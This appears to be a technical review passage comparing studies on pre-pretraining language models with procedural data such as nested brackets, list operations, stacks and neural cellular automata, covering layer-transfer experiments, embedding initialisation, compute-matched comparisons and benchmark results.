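After training on a program, some attention heads concentrate on a few tokens. Jiang and colleagues found that transferring only the three sharpest heads preserved the benefit, while transferring the three most diffuse heads gave none. To test whether sharpness alone was enough, they trained a model without procedural data and added a penalty that pushed three of its heads to the same sharpness. It did much worse at recall than a model with heads trained on Stack, so a head must also attend to the right tokens.

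### Carrying over attention layers or MLP layers alone

A transformer alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) process each position separately. To find where the useful operations were stored, Jiang and colleagues kept only one kind of layer from the procedural stage and started the rest from random weights. These are the results for recall:

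| Program | Whole model | Attention only | MLP only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets | 98.3% | 11.6% | 8.7% |
| Identity | 18.8% | 99.0% | 7.0% |
| Reverse | 33.3% | 98.6% | 7.3% |
| Stack | 55.2% | 98.9% | 7.1% |
| Set | 18.9% | 88.9% | 8.3% |
| Union | 9.8% | 11.7% | 8.2% |

A model that had learned to copy lists was poor at recall when all its layers were kept, but nearly perfect when only its attention layers were kept. Copying had evidently trained the attention layers to find earlier tokens, while the other layers had become too specialised in copying to work well for recall. Comparing only whole models would have suggested that copying hardly helps.

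With nested brackets, by contrast, neither the attention layers nor the MLP layers helped on their own, and only the whole model reached 98%. So although attention layers often carry the useful part, the study's strongest single result depends on several parts of the model working together.

If different programs train different parts of a model, researchers should be able to combine parts from two models. Jiang and colleagues joined the attention layers of a model trained on Set to the MLP layers of a model trained on Rule 110, then trained the combination on each test.

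| Starting weights | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 | 57.4 |
| Set, whole model | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 | 52.6 |
| Set, attention only | 88.9 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 | 80.6 |
| Rule 110, whole model | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 | 62.0 |
| Rule 110, MLP only | 8.7 | 63.1 | 70.5 | 77.1 | 54.9 |
| Set attention with Rule 110 MLP | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 | 89.3 |

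The combination raised the average from 57.4% to 89.3%, and about two thirds of that increase came from recall. Set's attention layers alone reached an average of 80.6%, so they accounted for most of the increase. They had worsened only reversed addition, and adding the Rule 110 layers repaired that skill, raising it from 54.4% to 82.9%. Addition and sorting barely changed when the Rule 110 layers were added.

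On their own, the Rule 110 layers scored 70.5% on reversed addition, below the 76.4% of a random start, so they don't simply contain a skill that can be moved to another model. The combined model's 82.9% is not clearly better than a random start, because scores on this test varied by around 20 points between seeds. The experiment shows that parts trained on different programs can work together, at least in a two-layer model, but it is weaker evidence that each part contributes its own operation.

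### From small tests to natural text and code

For natural text, Jiang and colleagues used models with 124 million parameters and first tried the programs on small collections of English and Java. Set and Union helped with both, while Sort helped only with English. The researchers then used these three programs with larger collections: C4, CodeParrot (Python code with its comments) and DeepMind-Math (mathematical questions in words and symbols).

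| Text | Amount of text in the baseline | Procedural tokens | Text needed to match the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 655 million tokens | 2.1 million | 55% |
| CodeParrot | 1 billion tokens | 2.1 million | 67% |
| DeepMind-Math | 1.6 billion tokens | 10.4 million | 86% |

On C4, 2.1 million tokens of lists replaced nearly 300 million tokens of web text. In the additive comparison, the same 2.1 million tokens made up only 0.1–0.3% of the text but improved results on all three collections. The addition is too small for the extra computation to explain the improvement.

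More procedural data did not always help. Jiang and colleagues tried up to 20 million tokens, but 2 to 4 million were enough for a clear gain. With Set and Union, models that had learned the program moderately well did best on C4. With Sort, the better a model learned the program, the better it did on text. Lists drawn from 25 or 50 symbols helped less than lists drawn from 100. A developer would have to tune the program, the length of the lists and the number of steps, and the best settings differed between English and code.

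In larger models, Jiang and colleagues used Union and measured perplexity on natural text and code:

| Model | Text | Without Union | With Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 1.6 billion tokens of C4 | 40.3 | 39.0 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 6.6 billion tokens of C4 | 28.8 | 27.3 |
| 350 million parameters | 4.8 billion tokens of CodeParrot | 4.97 | 4.62 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 10.5 billion tokens of CodeParrot | 3.45 | 3.36 |

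For the largest model on C4, perplexity fell by 5%, or about 0.05 nats of loss. In another comparison at this size, 82 million procedural tokens let the model match the baseline with 66% of the C4 text and 75% of the code. These are large savings, but the C4 models trained on only about five tokens per parameter. A model is still learning a great deal from text at that stage, so the savings may not last in longer training. Results from one program also may not hold for another, and Set did considerable harm in a later experiment at three billion parameters.

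The larger models did improve on BLiMP, a test of grammar. Accuracy rose from 71.5% to 72.9% at 350 million parameters and from 73.2% to 75.5% at 1.3 billion, a bigger gain than Hu and colleagues had obtained with brackets. Merging lists involves no phrases or agreement, so the gain doesn't show that the first stage taught anything specifically grammatical.

Other benefits were mostly small. Accuracy at completing Python code rose from 60.5% to 62.1% after fine-tuning, and accuracy on easy science questions rose from 37.3% to 38.2%. The small code model solved some short programming problems after procedural training, while the baseline solved none in up to 80 attempts. On the language-understanding benchmark GLUE, scores fell slightly on two tasks, judging grammaticality and recognising paraphrases.

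Jiang and colleagues repeated the layer test on text. Carrying over only the attention layers worked best for Java without comments, only the MLP layers for English, and the whole model for material that mixes language with code or mathematics. With only the MLP layers carried over, a model matched the C4 baseline with 42% of the text instead of 55%. This is hard to explain if the benefit comes from looking up earlier tokens, because MLP layers can't move information between positions. Researchers usually associate MLP layers with stored facts, but lists of random symbols contain no facts. Jiang and colleagues leave open why the MLP layers help.

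### Inferring a new rule for every sequence

A program such as Set uses the same rule in every sequence, so a model can learn the rule once and reuse it. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) wanted data in which the rule changes from one sequence to the next. They hypothesised that reasoning in language models depends more on the structure of text than on its meaning, and that sufficiently varied abstract data could supply some of that structure.

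They used the neural cellular automata described earlier, whose rule is a small random network $f_\theta$. To find the next colour of cell $i$, the program passes the colours of the cell and its eight neighbours, $c_{N(i)}^{(t)}$, to this network, which gives each of the ten colours a score:

$$c_i^{(t+1)} \sim \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{f_\theta\big(c_{N(i)}^{(t)}\big)}{\tau}\right).$$

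The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With $\tau = 0.001$, the colour with the highest score is almost always chosen, so the grid is nearly predictable for a model that knows the rule. Working out the rule is harder. It covers $10^9$ possible neighbourhoods, but a 1,024-token sequence shows fewer than 4,000 cell changes, so a model can't just memorise a table of cases.

To discard rules that were too simple, Lee and colleagues used gzip, a common program for compressing files. They calculated

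$$r = 100 \times \frac{\text{compressed size}}{\text{original size}}$$

and kept sequences with $r$ above 50. This measures only how repetitive a sequence looks to gzip. Pure noise would also pass, so the filter works only because every sequence comes from a rule.

The main model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 164 million automaton tokens, then on one of three collections of text or code. Lee and colleagues compared it with models that trained first on the same amount of nested brackets or natural text. The table gives perplexity at the end of training, averaged over four seeds. OpenWebText contains web pages, OpenWebMath mathematical web text, and FineWeb-Edu educational web pages.

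| First stage | OpenWebText | OpenWebMath | CodeParrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 8.11 | 1.92 |
| C4 | 14.69 | 8.14 | 1.89 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 14.66 | 8.16 | 1.89 |
| Nested brackets | 14.36 | 7.91 | 1.85 |
| Cellular automata | 13.82 | 7.70 | 1.84 |

Cellular automata lowered perplexity by 4–6%, and the models reached the baseline's final perplexity up to 1.6 times as fast. On code, the automata were barely better than brackets. The relative gain on web text fell from 8.6% with 400 million parameters to 5.7% with 1.6 billion, but Lee and colleagues report that some gain remains at three billion parameters and 98 billion tokens of text.

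Lee and colleagues' most surprising claim is that automata prepare a model better than natural text does. The table's comparison with 164 million extra tokens of C4 is a weak test of this, because they add less than 2% to the 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried 1.6 billion tokens of C4, about ten times as much data as the automata supplied. The automaton model still had 5% lower perplexity, but a later reproduction did not find this advantage.

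Scores on reasoning tests improved less consistently. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 3.8% to 4.4% with one attempt and from 36.6% to 37.9% with 32 attempts. On a programming test, a small gain with one attempt disappeared with 32 attempts. On BigBench-Lite, a mixed collection of reasoning tasks, the automaton model did slightly worse than the baseline with one attempt but much better with four (36.5% against 25.9%).

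### What the automata change inside the model

Lee and colleagues also tested whether better starting weights could explain their gains. For a model with 400 million parameters, perplexity on OpenWebText was 17.83 without automaton training and 16.32 with it. Keeping only simple statistics of the automaton-trained weights gave a perplexity of 17.77. The statistics accounted for about 4% of the gain, far less than the three fifths that Wu and colleagues found for Set. This may be because Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on small datasets, while Lee and colleagues trained on billions of tokens, which could be enough for a model to recover from poorly scaled weights.

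Models trained on automata developed induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If `A B` appeared earlier and the model reads `A` again, the head attends to the earlier `B`, which makes `B` easier to predict. Lee and colleagues tested models on repeated sequences of random tokens and found 22 times as many heads with this attention pattern in automaton-trained models as in untrained ones. This supports the idea that abstract data can teach a lookup operation. But natural text also produces induction heads, and a comparison with untrained models doesn't show that automata produce better ones.

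In their layer test, re-randomising the attention layers after the automaton stage did the most damage for both web text and code. Keeping the trained MLP layers made web text harder to learn. Jiang and colleagues had found the opposite for English, where MLP layers were the most useful part to carry over. The two studies used different programs and model sizes, and either difference may explain the disagreement. For now, the evidence favours attention layers as the part that carries the benefit for code, but it does not settle which layers do so for English.

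The best kind of automaton also depends on the text the model trains on next. Web text benefited most from the least compressible automata, with $r$ above 50, while code benefited most from those between 30 and 40. Web text has an $r$ of 60 to 70 and code about 32, so Lee and colleagues suggest matching the complexity of the generated data to that of the target. With only two colours, the gain kept growing as they added automaton data, but with ten or fifteen it levelled off, so more complex rules were not always better.

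### Formal derivations and random networks

*Logic Before Language* (2026) applies the same approach to formal derivations, which are closer to LIME's original subject. The generated data comes from three families of logic. The model learns to write the next step of a derivation, one character at a time, and only errors in that step count towards the loss. The operation being taught is inference, so the data is a more direct attempt to prepare a model for reasoning than lists or grids are.

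The other extreme is data with no recognisable operation behind it. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) generated sequences with 1,000 small, untrained recurrent networks with random weights. These networks read and write one token at a time and keep a running memory. Their output looks like noise, but each token depends on earlier ones through this memory.

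To test whether such data would help a model cope with low-quality text, Guo and colleagues replaced a fraction of the C4 training sequences with random tokens and measured loss on clean text. In a model with one billion parameters and 15% of the sequences replaced, 65 million tokens from the random networks let it match the baseline with 49% less pretraining text. Across the noise levels tested at this size, they lowered the final loss by 0.10 to 0.15 nats, while a first stage on C4 lowered it only marginally. In smaller models, crossing brackets helped less than the random networks, and fully random tokens hardly helped. The random networks also helped with naturally low-quality web pages.

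Guo and colleagues measured how much corrupted tokens attended to other corrupted tokens, and found that the difference from the baseline emerged only gradually during training on the noisy text, so the model did not start out with a way to ignore noise. The first stage seems to have changed what the model learned from that text, which is a less direct benefit than reusing a finished operation.

The random networks are also hard to reconcile with the view that a model benefits from practising particular operations, because they don't copy, sort or deduplicate anything. Imitations of their output that matched only the frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples gave almost none of the benefit, so longer patterns must matter. Variety mattered too. Data from one or ten networks did little, and clear gains appeared with about 100. When the networks had much larger memories, the gain nearly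 disappeared, probably because their output became too hard to learn. These results fit Lee and colleagues' explanation better than the idea that the model learns a list of separate skills. A model that sees many learnable rules may get better at finding whatever pattern is in its context, even if none of those rules resembles anything in English.

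## The view that natural text is the better use of compute

Abstract data may teach a model something, but training on it takes compute that could go to natural text instead. Stern and colleagues found that no kind of generated data beat natural text on held-out loss in any of their compute-matched experiments. They also found that a published gain from cellular automata depends on the method used to set a model's random starting weights.

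### The starting size of the token embeddings

Stern and colleagues began by repeating one of Lee and colleagues' experiments with the original code. They trained a 400-million-parameter model on 164 million automaton tokens and then on about 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText. Its perplexity was 5.4% lower than that of a model trained on OpenWebText alone. Lee and colleagues had reported an 8.6% reduction, but they had not specified the model's exact shape or how they divided the data, so some difference was likely.

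They then changed a single number. The embedding table, which gives each token its vector, starts out filled with random numbers. In the original code these had a standard deviation of 1. Stern and colleagues reduced it to 0.02, the value that the code already used for the body of the network. This table sets the original baseline's perplexity to 100:

| Standard deviation of the embeddings | Without automata | With automata |
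|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 94.6 |
| 0.02 | 91.0 | about the same |

The smaller embeddings cost nothing and helped more than the automata had. Once they were in place, the automata made no measurable difference.

The starting size of the embeddings could matter for two reasons. First, each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector that started as the embedding, and the longer that vector is at the start, the less the layers' early additions change it. In this model a vector has 1,024 entries, so its starting length is about 32 if the entries have a standard deviation of 1, and about 0.64 if they have a standard deviation of 0.02. Second, size affects how quickly training changes the embeddings, because common optimisers move every weight by a similar amount per step, whatever its size. A step of 0.001 changes a typical entry by 0.1% when the standard deviation is 1 and by 5% when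 it is 0.02. Large random embeddings therefore stay close to their starting directions for longer, and related words take longer to develop similar vectors. *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (2025) reports a similar effect in models with large starting weights, whose token vectors stayed nearly perpendicular to one another. These models captured little of the relations between tokens and generalised worse.

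But 0.02 isn't always the better choice. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes it as part of the standard GPT-2 recipe, and other developers prefer larger embeddings. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports good results with 0.5. The models in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* start with small entries but multiply them by the square root of the number of entries in a vector, which also gives 0.5. In *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026), the output of the attention layers drowned out the embeddings, and amplifying the embeddings lowered the loss by 0.02.

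The embeddings' slow learning may therefore have been more of a problem than their initial size. NanoChat, the training code Stern and colleagues use for their other experiments, can also start embeddings at a standard deviation of 1, but it trains them at the very high learning rate of 0.3. Their reproduction doesn't separate the two explanations. It is also unclear what the automata contributed that better embeddings made unnecessary.

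Lee and colleagues argue that their gains are not "fragile artifacts of initialization", because the gains last through 98 billion tokens of text in a model with three billion parameters. This is good evidence that the gains don't soon fade. But the comparison used only one initialisation scheme, so it's unclear whether a better-initialised baseline would have caught up.

In their reproduction, Stern and colleagues did not look for the best amount of automaton data under the new embedding scale, so they may have understated what automata can add there. Initialisation may also matter less in larger models. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) reduced the starting scale of the weights, and loss fell by about 0.05 nats in a model with 100 million parameters. That is about 5% in perplexity, similar to the automaton gain. With 1.5 billion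 parameters, loss fell by only 0.003 nats, although two changes to the architecture restored the benefit. They varied the scale of the weights in general, not just the embeddings, so their result is only a rough guide to this case.

### Extra training when text is scarce

Stern and colleagues next trained models on generated data, either brackets or automata, in addition to a fixed amount of natural text. They used a 336-million-parameter model and 50 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. For each amount of text, they tried three initialisations and several amounts of generated data, tuned the learning rates and batch sizes, and averaged the final results over three seeds.

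With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, both brackets and automata gave a lower loss than the best baseline. The best runs often needed far more generated data than text. With automata, they used 500 million generated tokens at both text budgets, and with brackets, the best run at 100 million tokens of text used a billion. So abstract data can teach a model something useful about language even when the baseline starts well, provided text is very scarce.

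With a billion tokens of text, the result depended on which of three initialisation schemes was used. The best scheme, which NanoChat uses, bases the size of each layer's random weights on the layer's dimensions and sets some output weights to zero. Under this scheme, any improvement from training on brackets or automata was within the normal variation between seeds. Under the other two schemes, which came from earlier studies, the generated data still helped, but the baselines were worse.

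The tuned settings also support this view. At a billion tokens, the best learning rates found in the search were 0.000006 for the generated bracket data and 0.02 for the text, with the same optimiser for the main weights in both stages. A model barely changes at a rate more than 3,000 times lower, so the best bracket stage found was close to having none.

### Replacing text with generated data

In the compute-matched experiments, the generated data took the place of some natural text. Besides brackets and automata, Stern and colleagues tested real program code and a new kind of procedural data designed to make a model look things up. In the new data, a program declares names with random values and later refers back to them:

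`declare k M P`  
`declare w t H`  
`reference k M P`

To predict `M P` in the last line, a model has to find the earlier declaration of `k`. Names can also go out of scope, as variables do in a program. If practice at looking things up is what helps a model learn language, this data should provide that practice.

| Natural text available | Training budget | Share for generated data |
|---|---|---|
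| 100 million tokens, repeated as needed | $10^{18}$ operations | 1%, 5% or 10% |
| Unlimited | 1, 3 or 9 × $10^{18}$ operations | 1% or 5% |
| Unlimited, for a model with 881 million parameters | 50 billion tokens | 1% |

In the first setting, brackets, automata and the lookup data all gave a higher loss than further passes over the same 100 million tokens. The loss rose as the share of generated data grew to 5% and then levelled off. This setting looks like the most favourable one for generated data, because a model learns less from text it has already seen.

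This result does not cover text that a language model writes. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), a generator produced new text from the scarce natural text, and training on it brought significant gains over repeating the natural text. However, that comparison matched the number of training tokens, and producing the new text used 19–27% of the total compute. A strict compute-matched test would give the repetition runs this extra compute too.

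In the second setting, Stern and colleagues tuned model size and learning rates separately for each method and budget. The table shows bits per byte on held-out FineWeb text.

| First stage | $10^{18}$ | 3 × $10^{18}$ | 9 × $10^{18}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9794 | 0.9234 | 0.8733 |
| Web text from C4, 5% | 0.9804 | 0.9238 | 0.8735 |
| Automata, 1% | 0.9803 | 0.9239 | 0.8751 |
| Automata, 5% | 0.9830 | 0.9272 | 0.8765 |
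| Crossing brackets, 1% | 0.9802 | 0.9248 | 0.8765 |
| Crossing brackets, 5% | 0.9828 | 0.9270 | 0.8763 |
| Lookup data, 5% | 0.9827 | 0.9265 | 0.8758 |
| Code, 5% | 0.9822 | 0.9270 | 0.8753 |

A 5% share of generated data made the models only 0.2–0.4% worse. Judging by how much the baseline improved from one compute budget to the next, training with 5% less compute would make a model about 0.3% worse, so the generated data had about the same effect as leaving that compute unused.

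The 1% results are too close to the baseline to show whether a small amount of synthetic data helps or harms slightly. Stern and colleagues tuned their models with a search program in which a language model proposes the next settings to try. For 1% automata at the smallest budget, this program reached a loss 0.0028 bits per byte lower than a standard search method did. That difference is about three times the gap between 1% automata and the baseline, so better tuning could easily reverse the gap, though it is unlikely to uncover a gain of several per cent.

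A curve was fitted to each method's results at the three compute budgets to see whether generated data might become worthwhile with more compute. No method improved significantly faster than the baseline as compute increased. The largest budget is only nine times the smallest, so these curves are weak evidence about much larger models.

The third setting tests longer training. The baseline trained on 50 billion tokens of text, or about 57 per parameter, while the other models trained on 0.5 billion tokens of brackets or automata and 49.5 billion of text. Most of the earlier gains came from models with far fewer tokens per parameter. In the longer run, neither brackets nor automata lowered the final loss.

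### Benchmark scores and untested settings

Models trained with generated data also mostly matched the baseline on benchmarks. Stern and colleagues tested grammar with BLiMP and broader abilities with DCLM CORE, which averages results from 22 tests of knowledge, common sense, reading and symbol manipulation, scaled so that random guessing scores zero. The 881-million-parameter models scored 0.263 on CORE without generated data, 0.264 with automata data and 0.262 with bracket data.

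There were a few exceptions. When text was limited to 100 million tokens, a 10% share of lookup data raised BLiMP accuracy from 72.1% to 73.1%. In the additive test with 50 million tokens of text, brackets raised the CORE score from 0.024 to 0.032, but baselines with the other two initialisations scored 0.030 and 0.031.

The largest improvement came at the smallest of the three compute budgets. The baseline scored 0.088 on CORE, while models that began with lookup data scored 0.097 and 0.108, and one that began with code scored 0.104. But a model that began with ordinary web pages from C4 scored 0.106, so the gain did not depend on generated data. The baseline scored lowest of all the methods at the middle budget and highest at the largest, which looks more like noise than a trend. Scores on some individual tests within the two benchmarks shifted clearly, though in both directions and without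 a consistent pattern, so a benefit to one narrow skill remains possible.

All of these models had fewer than a billion parameters, whereas *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports gains at three and seven billion. Stern and colleagues also tried very few shares of procedural data, and none in the compute-matched tests was as low as the 0.1–0.3% of the text at which Jiang and colleagues had found gains. For the 881-million-parameter models, Stern and colleagues tried only four learning rates with one seed each, although they gave the baseline the same search. The tokenizer, architecture and text also differ from those of earlier studies, and Riazhskykh and colleagues had shown that the tokenizer alone can determine whether training on brackets helps.

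### Forgetting the generated data

Stern and colleagues suggest that abstract data may fail to help because models forget what they learned from it. To test this, they used 5% of a larger compute budget, 2.7 × $10^{19}$ operations, to train on brackets, automata or code, and kept measuring how well the model predicted that data after training switched to text. Both stages had to use the same vocabulary, because the model could not predict bracket tokens if they were removed after the first stage.

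In all three cases, the model's loss on the generated data fell during the first stage and began to rise as soon as training switched to natural text. When the same data was instead mixed into every batch at 5%, the model kept improving on it throughout training. Loss on natural text was lower with mixing than with a separate first stage, but the difference was not significant for every kind of data. The runs were not tuned, and the two schedules used different learning rates, so the effect of mixing on text loss remains uncertain.

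People who hold this view reason that if the useful tendencies had survived, the model should have kept at least part of its skill on the generated data. But a model can do badly on brackets without having forgotten how they work. After long training on English, it has learned that bracket tokens almost never appear. If it now gives all of them together a probability of 1/1,000 but still divides this correctly among the brackets that could come next, its loss rises by ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats per token, even though it keeps track of open brackets as well as before. Scoring only how the model divides probability among the bracket tokens would show whether it has forgotten how brackets work or has only learned to expect them less often.

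Stern and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer it with their result on code. Most tokens in code, such as those in comments and variable names, also occur in ordinary text, so the model should still assign them probability. Its loss on code rose anyway. In the compute-matched runs, models that started with code were also not clearly better at predicting code by the end than models without a code stage. This is good evidence that models forget much of what is specific to code.

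Worse prediction of code after training on text is weaker evidence that models forget the general operations that code may have taught them. The word "for" is common in both English and Python, but different words follow it. A model that now expects English after "for" will predict Python worse, even if it can still find the earlier mention of a variable. The evidence from brackets and automata is weaker still, because the first stage used learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.00006, while training on text used 0.03. Text might overwrite what a model learned at such low rates more easily than what it learned at the rates earlier studies used. Code had the same learning rate in both stages, so this objection does not apply to it.

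The mixing runs raise a further doubt about Stern and colleagues' recommendation to use retention as a sign of lasting benefit. The models in those runs kept their skill at brackets and automata to the end but showed no clear gain on text.

### A benefit that lasts without a lower loss

In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on the Stack task can benefit a model without lowering its loss on text. They trained a model with 135 million parameters on Stack, then on 2.7 billion tokens of educational web pages, and finally on questions that take several steps to answer. For example, to say where a film's director was born, a model must first identify the director.

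On MuSiQue, a set of such questions, the Stack stage raised the score by 3.9 points on a 100-point measure of overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Loss on the web pages was about the same with and without Stack. To check whether the advantage faded, Shinnick and colleagues also copied the models at several points during training on text and trained each copy to answer questions. The models that had started with Stack did better every time. At 360 million parameters, the benefit was less consistent, with gains on two of three question sets and a slightly higher loss on text.

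The Stack data made up about 1% of training and was added to the text rather than replacing any of it, so the comparison does not show that Stack is a better use of compute than practice on similar questions would be. But the gain was specific to questions in which each step depends on the previous one, which a little extra training does not easily explain. As a control, Shinnick and colleagues kept the same input sequences but removed the oldest item each time instead of the newest, which turns the stack into a queue. Models trained on the queue answered questions worse than models with no abstract training.

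The Stack stage helped most when it came before the text. Placing it a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through training on text gave smaller gains, and placing it after the text gave none. This counts against moving abstract data later, but it does not directly test Stern and colleagues' proposal to mix such data into every batch, because Shinnick and colleagues inserted whole stages. Stern and colleagues also accept that abstract data may shape narrow skills that their averages miss. Text loss was much the same with the stack, the queue or no first stage, so the measure behind Stern and colleagues' main conclusion would not have revealed the difference.

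## Why results on abstract data conflict: scale, baselines and what is carried over

Stern and colleagues concluded that abstract data is not worth the compute it takes. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi and colleagues trained much larger models and concluded that abstract data improves them for little compute. Both groups tested crossing brackets and neural cellular automata, and both used abstract data for roughly 1–5% of training. Their results conflict less than their conclusions, because they used different measures of success and trained their models differently.

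### Gains from 500 million to seven billion parameters

Most earlier experiments used no more than about a billion parameters and a few billion tokens, usually of web text. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether the gains would last with larger models, longer training and the mixed text that developers use. They trained models with 500 million, one billion and three billion parameters on about 21 billion tokens from each of four mixtures. One mixture, C4, is entirely web text. The other three are the recipes of the open models Marin (93% web text), SmolLM3 (80%, with the most code) and OLMo3 (77%, with many academic papers).

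Before the text, the models trained for 500 steps, or about 1.05 billion tokens, on one of five kinds of data:

- crossing brackets
- MP-Struct Core, in which markers show which brackets belong together
- Set, the task of removing duplicates from a list
- neural cellular automata
- natural text from the same mixture, as a control

The main results compare crossing brackets with the control at all three model sizes. The other three kinds of data were tested only at three billion parameters. Yamaguchi and colleagues carried every weight over to the next stage and reset the optimiser.

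This table shows the change in the models' average score on ten benchmarks, in percentage points, compared with a model trained only on the text mixture. The benchmarks cover reading comprehension, science questions, common sense, and predicting the last word of a passage. Each figure is an average over six checkpoints from the second half of training.

| Text mixture | 500 million | 1 billion | 3 billion |
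|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | +0.3 | +2.2 | +1.3 |
| SmolLM3 | +1.0 | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| OLMo3 | +0.7 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Marin | +1.4 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| **Mean with brackets** | +0.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| **Mean with the natural-text control** | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

The brackets helped in 11 of 12 combinations, and the gain did not shrink as the models grew. The control barely changed, so the extra 500 steps can't explain the gain.

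OLMo3 is the exception, but models trained on it barely improved with size even without brackets. Their average score was 42.5 at 500 million parameters and 42.8 at three billion, whereas the average for models trained on Marin rose from 47.2 to 54.3. Something other than the brackets held back the larger OLMo3 models, so they are a poor test of the brackets. Yamaguchi and colleagues do not know the cause, but they ruled out OLMo3's low share of web text, because the gain on Marin stayed at 2.0 points when they replaced enough of Marin's web text with mathematics to match that share.

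When they removed web text from Marin, leaving only code and mathematics, the gain fell to 0.2 points. They conclude that the benefit depends on web text. But their benchmarks are almost all in ordinary English, so a model that has seen little English has few chances to show a gain. Jiang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues had found that abstract data helped models predict code.

Most of these results come from single runs. Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated only one comparison, brackets against no brackets at three billion parameters on Marin, and the three seeds gave gains of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Those results are much steadier than those of Riazhskykh and colleagues, where whether brackets helped at all often depended on the seed. One possible reason is that Yamaguchi and colleagues used about two million tokens per step, far more than earlier studies, and larger batches make training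 less noisy. However, the comparison they repeated had the largest gain at three billion parameters, so the smaller gains could be less reliable. Still, if brackets made no difference and the 12 comparisons were independent, 11 or more would show a gain only about 0.3% of the time.

### What the saving of 21 billion tokens means

Yamaguchi and colleagues then trained three-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of C4 or Marin, and a seven-billion-parameter model on 75.5 billion tokens of Marin. The bracket models led at all 14 comparison points. Their average lead at three billion parameters was 1.0 point on C4 and 1.3 on Marin, and at seven billion it was 0.6. After 100 billion tokens, the smaller models still led by 1.6 points on C4 and 1.2 on Marin, with no sign that the lead was fading.

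The headline saving comes from the three-billion-parameter model on Marin. With about one billion tokens of brackets, it averaged 62.3 after 63 billion tokens of text, compared with 62.0 after 84 billion without brackets. The brackets therefore saved at least 21 billion tokens of text. On C4, the bracket model was also ahead throughout, but never by as much as 21 billion tokens.

The two scores come from the middle of training, before the learning rate drops over the last 10% of the run. Models usually improve quickly during that drop, and the baseline rose from 62.0 to 64.7 between 84 and 100 billion tokens. A developer who stopped the bracket run at 63 billion tokens would therefore have a worse model than the finished baseline. To measure the saving for a finished model, researchers would need to lower the learning rate earlier in a bracket run, for example between 70 and 79 billion tokens,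 and compare the result with the baseline at 100 billion.

### Scale does not explain the disagreement

Stern and colleagues describe their largest experiment as comparable to or larger than those in earlier work, and they include Yamaguchi and colleagues in that comparison. A standard estimate of the operations needed for training is

$$C \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}.$$

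This gives the following figures for the text stage:

| Study | Parameters | Tokens of text | Operations | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern and colleagues | 881 million | 50 billion | 2.6 × $10^{20}$ | 57 |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 500 million | 21 billion | 6.3 × $10^{19}$ | 42 |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 1 billion | 21 billion | 1.3 × $10^{20}$ | 21 |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 3 billion | 21 billion | 3.8 × $10^{20}$ | 7 |
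| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 3 billion | 100 billion | 1.8 × $10^{21}$ | 33 |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 7 billion | 75.5 billion | 3.2 × $10^{21}$ | 11 |

The two longest runs by Yamaguchi and colleagues used about 7 and 12 times as much compute as the largest run by Stern and colleagues. But scale can't be the main reason for the disagreement, because bracket data also helped at one billion parameters and 21 billion tokens, with half the compute of Stern and colleagues' largest run.

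Length of training relative to model size might matter more. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) describes the benefit of structured synthetic data as mostly efficiency and compares it with a computer vision result in which models without pretraining caught up with pretrained ones after longer training. If language models behave the same way, the advantage should disappear with enough text. Stern and colleagues trained on 57 tokens per parameter and found no advantage. Yamaguchi and colleagues used at most 42, in their 500-million-parameter models, where the average gain was smaller than at one or three billion parameters. However, the lead on Marin was as large at 33 tokens per parameter as at 7. Extending the one-billion-parameter runs to 57 billion tokens would give a direct comparison.

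Yamaguchi and colleagues added the brackets to the text instead of replacing some of it, but this matters little here. The three-billion-parameter baseline gained 1.2 points between 63 and 84 billion tokens of Marin, or about 0.06 points per billion tokens. Another billion tokens of text would therefore have added about 0.06 points, while a billion tokens of brackets added more than a point. On these benchmarks, brackets would very likely also improve results in a compute-matched comparison.

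### Benchmark scores, loss and a fair baseline

Stern and colleagues judge their models mainly by loss on held-out text, while Yamaguchi and colleagues use benchmark scores and, as Stern and colleagues point out, do not claim any improvement in loss. Both could be right, since Shinnick and colleagues found that training on stacks helped a small model answer multi-step questions but left its loss on text about the same.

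Stern and colleagues also tested their models on benchmarks. Their 881-million-parameter models scored about 0.263 on CORE with or without abstract data. CORE includes six of the ten benchmarks Yamaguchi and colleagues used, one of them in two versions. If those six improved by the average amounts Yamaguchi and colleagues found at one billion parameters, and nothing else in CORE changed, the CORE score would rise by only about 0.007, which is less than the standard deviation between seeds (0.008–0.009). With three seeds per method, Stern and colleagues could easily have missed a gain of this size.

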